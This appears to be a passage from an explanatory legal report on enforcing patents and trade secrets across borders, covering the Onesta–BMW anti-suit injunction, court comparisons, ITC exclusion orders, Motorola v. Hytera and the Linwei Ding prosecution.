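Onesta had already asserted one of the US patents against Qualcomm and Nvidia in April 2025, in Texas and at the US International Trade Commission. The Texas cases were waiting for the Commission, which a government shutdown had delayed, according to Bill Dodge in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Waco Judge Enjoins Litigation of U.S. Patents in Germany*. Onesta said it wanted a "swift, thorough, and high-quality decision" from a single specialised court, as quoted in ip fray's *Eastern District of Munich*. The company added that BMW would benefit from defending itself at home.

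Two patent attorneys suggest another motive in Bloomberg Government's *BMW’s Fight Over US Patents in Germany Previews Battles to Come* (2026). Since *eBay*, American courts have rarely granted injunctions to patent owners that make no products, while European courts grant them more readily.

### The Texas injunction

On 15 December 2025 BMW sued Onesta in the Western District of Texas. It asked the court to rule that the US patents were invalid and that BMW had not infringed them, and to issue an anti-suit injunction. Such an injunction binds only the party, so the Munich judges could have continued, but a party that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. Klos notes that an American court could have seized assets or even jailed Onesta's managers.

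An anti-suit injunction works only if the court has jurisdiction over the party. Steptoe asks how an American court could stop a foreign patent owner with no such connection to the United States. A US statute gives a federal court in Virginia jurisdiction over foreign patent owners in cases about their US patents, but it is uncertain whether this would support an anti-suit injunction.

Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary order the day after BMW sued. On 13 January 2026 he granted an anti-suit injunction, ordering Onesta to end its Munich claims on the US patents but allowing its claim on the European patent to continue. Onesta appealed, and three days later the Federal Circuit temporarily suspended the injunction. Albright gave his written reasons on 13 February in *Order Granting Anti-Suit Injunction* (2026).

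Onesta then settled with Qualcomm. On 19 March it withdrew all three Munich cases and gave up any claims against BMW under the patents, according to Bardehle Pagenberg's *First German Long-arm Proceedings Before The Regional Court Of Munich I* (2026). The firm, which represented BMW, says Onesta must also pay the costs of the German proceedings. Dodge reports that Onesta asked the Federal Circuit to dismiss its appeal.

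### Were the judge's reasons good enough?

Albright applied the test used by federal courts in Texas. The two cases must involve the same parties, and the American case must resolve the relevant issues in the foreign one. The foreign case must also cause harm, such as frustrating an American policy or treating a party unfairly. The judge then weighs that harm against comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' courts.

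Onesta did not dispute the first part of the test. On harm, Albright found that the Munich suit threatened the American policy of deciding US patent cases in US courts. It also deprived BMW of a jury trial, of American procedures for gathering evidence, and of the chance to get a ruling on validity that would bind everyone.

The right to a jury does not by itself require American courts to hear the case. As Dodge points out, that right applies to damages claims in federal court generally, and American courts do not have to hear them all. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* makes a similar objection about evidence, since most countries allow much less evidence-gathering before trial than the United States does. The parties could also have asked American courts to help them obtain evidence for the Munich case. BMW was the accused infringer, and accused infringers often have to hand over more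 evidence than they receive.

BMW had a better argument about validity. If an American court finds a patent invalid, the owner can generally no longer enforce it against anyone, whereas a Munich ruling would have protected only BMW. But BMW could have sought the broader ruling in Texas or at the US patent office without stopping the Munich case.

According to Albright, Onesta mainly replied that owners of US copyrights can sue abroad. It cited *Lucasfilm* and *Creative Technology v. Aztech* (1995). In *Creative Technology*, the Ninth Circuit held that the American jurisdiction statute does not prevent foreign courts from hearing US copyright claims. Albright answered that patents are different because they go through a rigorous examination. That difference matters when validity is in dispute, but it does not rebut the Ninth Circuit's reading of the statute, because the relevant sentence bars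 state courts from hearing both patent and copyright cases and does not mention foreign courts.

Onesta also cited two patent cases. Albright distinguished one because an Italian court probably would not have needed to consider validity, and the other because a licence had specified where the parties should litigate. He relied heavily on *Voda* instead. But *Voda* concerned which cases American courts should accept, and Germany can make a different choice. The Paris Convention makes patents in different countries independent of each other, but it also doesn't forbid one country's courts to hear cases about another country's patents.

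Albright did not use a stronger argument from *Voda*. The majority in that case warned that foreign rulings on US patents would undermine the uniformity Congress sought when it sent patent appeals to the Federal Circuit. BMW could not have appealed to that court from Munich, but a ruling that bound only BMW and Onesta would have done little damage to uniformity.

Albright gave little weight to comity because this was a private dispute and his order affected only the US patents. He acknowledged that he knew of no earlier case in which a court had used such an injunction to end a foreign case that was filed first. Dodge's most convincing criticism is that Albright did not consider milder options. He could have let the Munich court decide whether to hear the claims, or let both cases continue until one produced a judgment. American courts could also have refused to recognise a German judgment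 later.

The Munich court might have paused part of the case anyway. *BSH* allows a pause when a related case is already pending outside the EU, and Onesta had asserted one of its two US patents in Texas almost six months earlier. BMW's own Texas suit would not have counted because BMW filed it after the Munich case began.

### What the withdrawal left undecided

No German court has decided whether *BSH* covers US patents, but the better reading is that it does. The ruling covers patents from any "third State" and does not distinguish between members of the European Patent Convention, such as Türkiye, and non-members, such as the United States. Bardehle Pagenberg considers it unclear whether the ruling applies to non-members. Dodge writes that the case involved only patents granted by EU countries, but it also involved a Turkish patent.

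There is also some doubt about whether American patent owners can use the *BSH* rule. Thomas Cotter, a law professor, notes in *Judge Albright Issues Antisuit TRO Relating to Assertion in Munich* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2025) that one paragraph of *BSH* refers to a patent owner domiciled in another EU country. He thinks an American owner can probably use the rule too. *Group Josi* (2000) supports that view, because the EU's highest court held there that the plaintiff's domicile generally does not matter.

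Another difficulty is that German courts hearing infringement cases normally leave the validity of a German patent to a separate court. That court cannot cancel a US patent, so the Munich judges would have had to consider BMW's invalidity defence themselves or leave it to an American court. If they had done neither, BMW would have faced the unfairness that the *Voda* majority feared.

The choice of remedy could matter most. Suppose BMW exports 50,000 affected cars a year at $60,000 each, and a reasonable royalty is $5 per car. A US court that refused an injunction would award about $250,000 a year, but a German injunction could stop $3 billion of exports a year. BMW would probably pay far more than the royalty to avoid that. Cotter asks whether European courts would apply American or domestic law to decide on an injunction. Rome II also applies the law governing infringement to remedies,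 within the limits of the court's own powers. This gives a defendant a good argument that *eBay* should apply in Munich, but the court never had to decide.

The Federal Circuit probably will not rule on Albright's order either, now that Onesta has asked to end its appeal. One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so Bardehle Pagenberg goes too far in saying the order established that US courts have exclusive jurisdiction over US patents. According to Dodge, Albright did not even adopt BMW's argument that the jurisdiction statute gives federal courts exclusive power.

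### A second injunction, against a case in China

Another Texas judge has followed Albright. Telebrands, an American company with a US patent on an expandable garden hose, used Amazon's complaint procedure to get Chinese competitors' hoses removed from the site. In March 2025, several months before Onesta sued in Munich, some of the competitors sued Telebrands in China for unfair competition. To rule on their claim, the Chinese court would have to decide whether the hoses infringed the US patent.

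Telebrands objected that only American courts could decide this, but that September the Chinese court rejected the objection, according to *Telebrands Corp v Yangjiang* (2026). The court called itself the most convenient forum because assessing the damages would take more work than deciding the patent question. Telebrands then sued in Texas, where Judge Xavier Rodriguez granted an anti-suit injunction on 22 June 2026. The order's title describes the injunction as agreed, so the Chinese companies may not have been contesting it by then.

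In *W.D. Texas Asserts the Exclusivity of U.S. Jurisdiction in Patent Cases* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026), Hannah Buxbaum objects that Rodriguez did not consider comity. The omission is more serious here than in BMW's case because the injunction blocked a claim under Chinese law. The Chinese companies do not appear to have asked their court to stop Telebrands from suing in the United States, so both cases could have continued.

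A strict rule that only American courts may interpret US patents would also complicate licence disputes in foreign courts. If a carmaker owes royalties only on cars that a US patent covers, a German court hearing a payment dispute has to interpret the patent to decide which cars those are.

### Where this could lead

Anti-suit injunctions can provoke opposing orders. A Chinese court barred the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia from bringing intellectual property claims against its Chinese subsidiary anywhere in the world. In November 2026 a Dutch court forbade the subsidiary to enforce that injunction in the EU, according to Cotter's *Antisuit Injunctions Have Not Gone Away* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2026). The dispute concerns trade marks, but Cotter believes the Chinese order is the first of its kind from a Chinese court since 2020.

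A paper discussed in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026) argues that the WTO's 2025 ruling against China's anti-suit injunctions does not generally forbid courts from hearing cases about foreign patents. On that reading, a Munich court could hear a US patent case. Albright's order would also be easier to defend under the ruling than China's injunctions, because Onesta could still enforce its European patent in Germany.

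Dodge considers it inevitable that other patent owners will assert US patents in European courts. Steptoe expects some to incorporate in parts of the United States where federal courts are more reluctant to grant anti-suit injunctions. Not every defendant will want to block a European case. The attorneys writing for Bloomberg Government expect European courts to award only a fraction of what an American jury would, and the proceedings usually cost much less. A European carmaker that is confident of avoiding an injunction against infringement might therefore prefer to defend a US patent case at home.

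## How can rights be enforced against a company abroad?

A company can sue a foreign rival in any country where the rival makes or sells its products, but it can collect damages only where the rival has money or property that a court can reach. No worldwide treaty requires countries to enforce each other's patent judgments, so an order that stops sales or imports is often more useful than an award of damages. US law covers more conduct abroad for trade secret theft than for patent infringement. The US government can also prosecute trade secret thieves and impose sanctions on companies that benefit from a theft.

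### From buying the product to defending the patent

If a supplier in Shenzhen copies a Californian company's braking controller and sells it to carmakers in China, Germany and the United States, the Californian company first has to check where it holds patents. A Chinese patent would let it sue to stop production at the factory, which would cut off the supply to all three countries. A US or German patent covers only the controllers that reach that country.

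The owner then needs evidence, which it can get by buying a controller in each country and testing it. In China, owners usually buy the product in front of a notary, who records the seller, the packaging and the receipt, because Chinese courts give notarised evidence considerable weight. The owner may also need a court to order disclosure of the software.

Before an American case can proceed, the owner must serve the supplier with the complaint. Under the 1965 Hague Service Convention, the owner sends translated papers to China's Ministry of Justice, which arranges delivery. This often takes many months, and China does not let plaintiffs mail the papers themselves. The owner can avoid the delay by serving the supplier's American subsidiary, if it has one that counts as its agent. In Germany, the owner can wait for a trade fair, where a bailiff can deliver a preliminary injunction to the supplier's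 stand. German courts sometimes grant these injunctions within days.

The owner could instead sue the carmakers that sell cars containing the controller, because they infringe too. They are easier to serve with court papers and have more money, but they may also be the customers the owner hopes to win back.

Any defendant will probably challenge the patent's validity. American courts and the Unified Patent Court (UPC) can decide infringement and validity together. Germany's infringement courts leave validity to a separate patent court, and China's leave it to the patent office. A German infringement court may therefore order the defendant to stop selling before anyone has decided whether the patent is valid. The court can pause the case if the patent seems likely to be found invalid, but the owner often gets an injunction before the validity ruling and can use it in negotiations.

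### American, European and Chinese courts compared

| | United States | Germany | UPC | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a first decision | About 2.5 years to trial | About a year on infringement, two on validity | Aims to hold the hearing within a year | Often about a year after service |
| Cost | About $4 million a side in large cases | Roughly €50,000 to €250,000 in a 2006 estimate | Court fees can exceed €300,000 in the largest cases | Court fee of 81,800 yuan on a 10 million yuan claim, plus lawyers |
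| Evidence from the rival | Documents, source code and sworn testimony | Court-ordered inspections, few documents | Inspections and orders for specified documents | Court orders to preserve or produce evidence |
| Injunction after a win | At the judge's discretion | Almost automatic | Usual | Usual |
| Damages | Lost profits or a royalty, up to tripled | Lost profits, a royalty or the infringer's profits | Similar to Germany | Similar, or up to 5 million yuan without proof of the amount; up to five times as much for serious wilful infringement |

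The American cost is the median for cases with more than $25 million at stake, from a 2019 survey by the American Intellectual Property Law Association. The German estimate comes from the European Patent Office and is old, so costs today are surely higher. In Germany and at the UPC the loser also pays part of the winner's costs. China's six-month target for ordinary civil trials does not apply when a party is foreign.

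Owners can obtain the most evidence in American courts, but a foreign defendant may resist handing it over. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. An American judge can order the defendant to produce the data anyway and, if it refuses, can let a jury assume that the data would have hurt its case. An owner suing in Germany or China can also ask American courts for help gathering evidence.

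Christopher Seaman, a law professor, studied patent injunctions in American courts over roughly the first seven years after *eBay*. Judges granted permanent injunctions to about 84% of winning patent owners that competed with the infringer and about 21% of those that did not. The Californian company would therefore have a good chance of getting an injunction.

For this supplier, a Chinese injunction would be the most useful because it would stop production at the factory. Chinese damages are usually much lower than American ones, but they are easier to collect. If the supplier has a German subsidiary, the patent owner could also use *BSH v. Electrolux* to sue the subsidiary in Germany for its infringements in several countries.

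### Why win rates mislead

In a study of Chinese patent infringement decisions from 2014, Renjun Bian (2018) found that patent owners won about 80% of the time, and foreign owners did slightly better than Chinese ones. Allison, Lemley and Schwartz (2014) found that owners won only 26% of American cases filed in 2008 and 2009 that produced a definitive ruling. These rates come from different sets of cases, so they don't show that a foreign company is three times as likely to win the same case in China.

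The studies did not compare the same kinds of dispute. Bian's sample included many cases about the appearance of products, which are usually simpler than disputes over software or lidar. Chinese courts also do not publish every decision. Foreign companies may sue in China only when their evidence is strong, since they cannot count on getting more evidence from the defendant later.

Suppose 100 companies in each of two countries have valid claims. In the first country, evidence is hard to get, so only 20 sue, and 16 of them win. In the second, 80 sue and 40 win. The win rate is 80% in the first country and only 50% in the second, but more than twice as many companies get a remedy in the second.

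Settlement distorts the figures further. Priest and Klein argued in 1984 that parties tend to settle cases with obvious outcomes, so the cases that reach judgment are mostly close ones. If both sides also have the same amount at stake, the win rate will tend towards 50% whether or not the law favours owners. One study found that Germany's patent court wholly or partly cancelled about 79% of the patents it ruled on from 2010 to 2013. That rate is also a poor guide to German patents in general, because rivals rarely spend money attacking a patent that neither threatens them nor looks weak.

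Kimberly Moore (2003) found that American parties won 64% of patent jury trials against foreign parties, but she found no such gap in trials decided by judges, which suggests some jury bias against foreigners. However, foreign companies may have settled different kinds of cases, which could also explain the gap, and her data are now more than 20 years old. For a patent owner choosing a court today, the way its judges have treated similar technology is a better guide than a national average.

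### Collecting the money

If the Shenzhen supplier loses in the United States, the court can seize its American bank accounts and stock, or order its American customers to pay the owner what they owe the supplier. If the supplier has no assets there, the owner must ask a court in another country to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, but the Supreme People's Court's 2021 guidelines on the subject do not cover intellectual property cases.

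The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires member countries to enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but it expressly excludes intellectual property. The exclusion probably covers trade secrets too, because the WTO's TRIPS agreement classifies them as intellectual property. EU countries enforce each other's patent judgments under separate EU rules.

A patent owner can make its rights easier to enforce abroad by putting an arbitration clause in its licences. More than 170 countries, including China, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Ouster and Hesai arbitrated their dispute under such a clause. An owner cannot use arbitration against a copyist that has not agreed to it.

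A company should therefore estimate what it can collect before it sues. Suppose an American case could bring $20 million, the company has a 60% chance of winning, and it expects to collect a quarter of any award. The claim is worth $3 million on average, less than the $4 million the case might cost. The company may still want to sue if it expects an injunction or a settlement.

A company that wins in the defendant's own country may still not be paid. In June 2024 China's Supreme People's Court ordered the electric carmaker WM Motor to pay its competitor Geely about 640 million yuan, or nearly $90 million, for using secrets that former Geely engineers had taken, a record for a Chinese trade secret case. But WM Motor had run out of money and begun bankruptcy proceedings the year before.

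### Exclusion orders

An owner that cannot collect damages may still keep the products out of the United States. The US International Trade Commission can issue an exclusion order, under which customs officers stop infringing goods at the border. The Commission's power covers the goods, so it can act even if the foreign company never responds. It usually decides within about a year and a half, and the *eBay* test does not apply.

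The owner has to show that it has, or is setting up, an American industry connected to the patent, for example through significant investment in a factory or engineering. An owner whose only American asset is the patent will usually fail. The president can disapprove an order for policy reasons within 60 days.

A limited exclusion order, the normal kind, covers only the companies that the owner named in its complaint. If the owner names only the Shenzhen supplier, other companies can still import cars that contain the controller, because the Federal Circuit held in *Kyocera v. ITC* (2008) that a limited order does not cover their products. A general exclusion order would cover those cars, but the owner must show that a limited order would be too easy to evade, or that there is a pattern of infringement and the source of the goods is hard to identify.

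The Commission cannot award damages, and its orders do not affect sales in other countries or AI models sent electronically. A company can also avoid an order by redesigning its product. After the Commission banned imports of some Apple Watches in 2023 for infringing Masimo's patents on measuring blood oxygen, Apple disabled the feature on watches it sold in the United States and kept selling them.

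### Trade secrets across borders

TRIPS sets the minimum standard for national trade secret laws. Article 39 defines a trade secret much as the EU directive does. WTO members must let a secret's owner prevent others from acquiring, disclosing or using it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That phrase covers breach of contract, breach of confidence, and acquisition by a third party that knew of such a breach or was grossly negligent in failing to know.

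TRIPS does not require countries to make trade secret theft a crime, and only governments can bring a complaint under it. National laws also differ in ways that matter more to an owner than the definition of a trade secret. Under Chinese law since 2019, if an owner shows that it protected the information and gives preliminary evidence of misappropriation, the defendant has to prove that the information was not a secret. This shift in the burden of proof partly makes up for the difficulty of getting documents from a Chinese defendant.

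The Trade Commission can also exclude goods made with stolen secrets, even if the theft happened entirely abroad. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), Amsted, an American maker of steel railway wheels, had licensed a secret casting process to Datong, a Chinese foundry. TianRui, another Chinese company, hired nine Datong employees, and the Commission found that they had disclosed the process. TianRui made wheels with it and exported them to the United States.

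The Federal Circuit upheld a ten-year exclusion order by two votes to one. It reasoned that the order targeted unfair imports, and it considered the conduct in China only to decide whether the imports were unfair. Amsted no longer used the process in the United States, but it still had a domestic industry to protect because the imported wheels competed with wheels it made there by another method. Judge Moore dissented, arguing that the statute did not reach conduct in China. She added that Amsted could have patented the process, which would have disclosed it to the public.

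Under the reasoning in *TianRui*, the Commission could bar imports of a car whose braking software came from trade secrets stolen in Germany. Seeking damages for a foreign theft requires a different legal procedure.

### Motorola v. Hytera

The leading case on damages for foreign sales concerns two-way radios. Hytera, a Chinese company, had struggled to develop its own digital radios and hired three engineers from Motorola. Before leaving Motorola, they downloaded thousands of confidential files, including source code. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), Hytera used this material to launch radios that were "functionally indistinguishable" from Motorola's. Motorola sued in Illinois in 2017.

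In February 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million. The trial judge reduced this to about $544 million, with $407 million for trade secret misappropriation and $136 million for copyright infringement. Two-thirds of the trade secret award was exemplary damages, which punish wilful misconduct.

Hytera objected that most of its sales were outside the United States. In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, upheld the whole trade secret award. It held that Hytera's marketing at American trade shows was enough for the federal statute to apply to its conduct abroad. An owner who proves such an act in the United States can recover damages on all sales the misappropriation caused, including those abroad, as Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) explains.

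Motorola could not recover copyright damages for foreign sales because it had not proved that anyone copied its code in the United States, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Explores Copyright and Trade Secret Extraterritoriality*. The court told the trial judge to reduce the copyright award substantially.

*More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) argues that the ruling stretches American law too far. The clause on foreign conduct dates from 1996, when the statute dealt with crimes, and the paper expresses surprise at how easily the court applied it to the civil claim that Congress added in 2016. The court has the better reading of the text, since the clause covers the whole chapter of the statute and Congress put the civil claim in that chapter. It is still remarkable that a few trade shows let an American court award damages for radios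 sold around the world.

Collecting the award has been much harder. Hytera's two American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in 2020. A court later ordered Hytera to pay royalties on its newer I-Series radios, but the company withheld about $49 million, saying that it could not afford the payment and that banks would not let it pay. In 2023 a judge held Hytera in contempt and proposed a worldwide ban on its sales of two-way radios. Hytera then paid, and the judge dropped the ban, according to Urgent Communications' *Judge purges contempt finding against Hytera*.

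Hytera had also asked a court in Shenzhen in 2022 to declare that its latest radios, the H-Series, did not use Motorola's secrets or infringe its copyrights. The Illinois judge fined it $1 million a day until it withdrew the case. According to NTD's *Chinese Company Targeted Motorola Trade Secrets, Fined $50 Million*, the appeals court upheld the fines and noted that Hytera had submitted false evidence and deleted documents. In August 2025 a judge again found Hytera in contempt, this time for selling a subsidiary for €75.5 million while it owed Motorola $489 million and was under an order not to transfer assets (Foretek, 2025, *Motorola Wins Contempt Order Over Hytera Subsidiary Sale*).

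By July 2026 Hytera had paid $232 million towards the judgment, and Motorola had also received $61 million in I-Series royalties, according to Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions recovers $232 million from Hytera*. Hytera has reported that it owes about $116 million more on the H-Series, but it is appealing the ruling that requires it to pay.

Motorola has therefore collected nearly $300 million, though it took more than nine years. It succeeded partly because Hytera sold radios in many countries and had a business to lose if it defied the court. A company that sold only in China could have ignored these orders much more easily. The case also shows the limits of exclusion orders. In 2018 the Trade Commission barred imports of some of Hytera's older radios for infringing Motorola's patents but cleared the redesigned I-Series. Motorola nevertheless earned royalties on the I-Series,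 because a redesign that avoids a patent may still use a trade secret.

The US government also prosecuted Hytera, which pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal Motorola's trade secrets. A judge fined the company $50 million in March 2026. He refused the government's request for more than $290 million in restitution because Hytera's payments in the civil case offset it, according to *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets* (Bott, 2026).

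### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's custom AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. According to the indictment, he avoided detection by pasting text into a notes application on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs.

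In June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. By early 2023, he was founding a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still working for Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power.

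Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. According to The Wire China, Google found out and told the FBI, whose agents broke down his door on 6 January 2024. The indictment says he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft and later expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. At trial, Ding's lawyer argued that the files were not trade secrets and that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The jury convicted him on all 14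 counts in January 2026.

Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June to order a new trial, but in August he overturned the seven espionage convictions. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding planned to give the government the secrets. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Justice Department had argued that Ding meant to help two state-controlled entities build a supercomputer and design chips. Chhabria was right to demand more than a link to China, because otherwise almost any theft for a Chinese startup that hoped for state customers could count as espionage. But a reasonable jury may have been able to infer from the talent application that Ding meant to help the state, and the appeal concerns whether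 it could.

The theft convictions stand, and each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than one year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The fine was $2,500 according to Miller, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

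Both sides are appealing. Ding wants the theft convictions overturned, and the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored. If the department wins, the court can reinstate the jury's verdict without another trial, and Ding could face a much longer sentence.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator that had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. The sanctions block the five entities' property in the United States and prohibit transactions with them, except imports of goods, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They also restrict bank transfers, large loans and American investment. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing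 blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### What prosecution and sanctions can add

Prosecutors can act on a theft faster than a company can through a civil suit. Google could have sued Ding, but it could not have searched his home or had him arrested. He might have been in Beijing with the files before a civil court ordered him to hand over his computer.

A thief who has little money also has more to fear from prison than from damages. Ding's short sentence weakens that threat, but other courts have been harsher. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, was sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams had sold his employer's secrets, whereas the government did not show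 that Ding had passed on Google's secrets.

Prosecution works less well against companies that stay abroad. The United States accused Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, of conspiring to steal DuPont's method of making a white pigment. An American engineer who had helped Pangang went to prison, but Pangang spent years disputing whether it had been properly served and whether state ownership gave it immunity. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped the case, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

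Sanctions do not require the company to appear in court, and they can reach people a civil suit might not. For example, Google would struggle to prove that an incubator misappropriated its secrets merely by investing in Ding's startup. The sanctions law also covers foreign companies that knowingly benefit from a significant theft, and the government need not prove this at trial first. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian and two of his companies for brokering stolen secrets, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

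The sanctions came quickly, but no court has decided whether MiraclePlus knew that Ding had taken files from Google. Two of the sanctioned entities are investment funds, so the sanctions may also hurt startups that had nothing to do with him. How much sanctions affect a company depends on how much it needs dollars, American investors or American suppliers. Zhisuan could still raise yuan from Chinese investors and buy from Chinese suppliers. The government could try to use the same law against foreign laboratories accused of distillation, but it would have to treat what they took as trade secrets.

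Prosecution and sanctions do little to compensate the owner. Google is due less than $190,000 from Ding, and the criminal case against Hytera brought Motorola no restitution. The owner also cannot control when the government acts or whether it continues. A civil suit is therefore the best option against a company like Hytera, which had sales and assets that courts could reach. Calling the FBI is a better choice against someone like Ding, who was about to leave the country.
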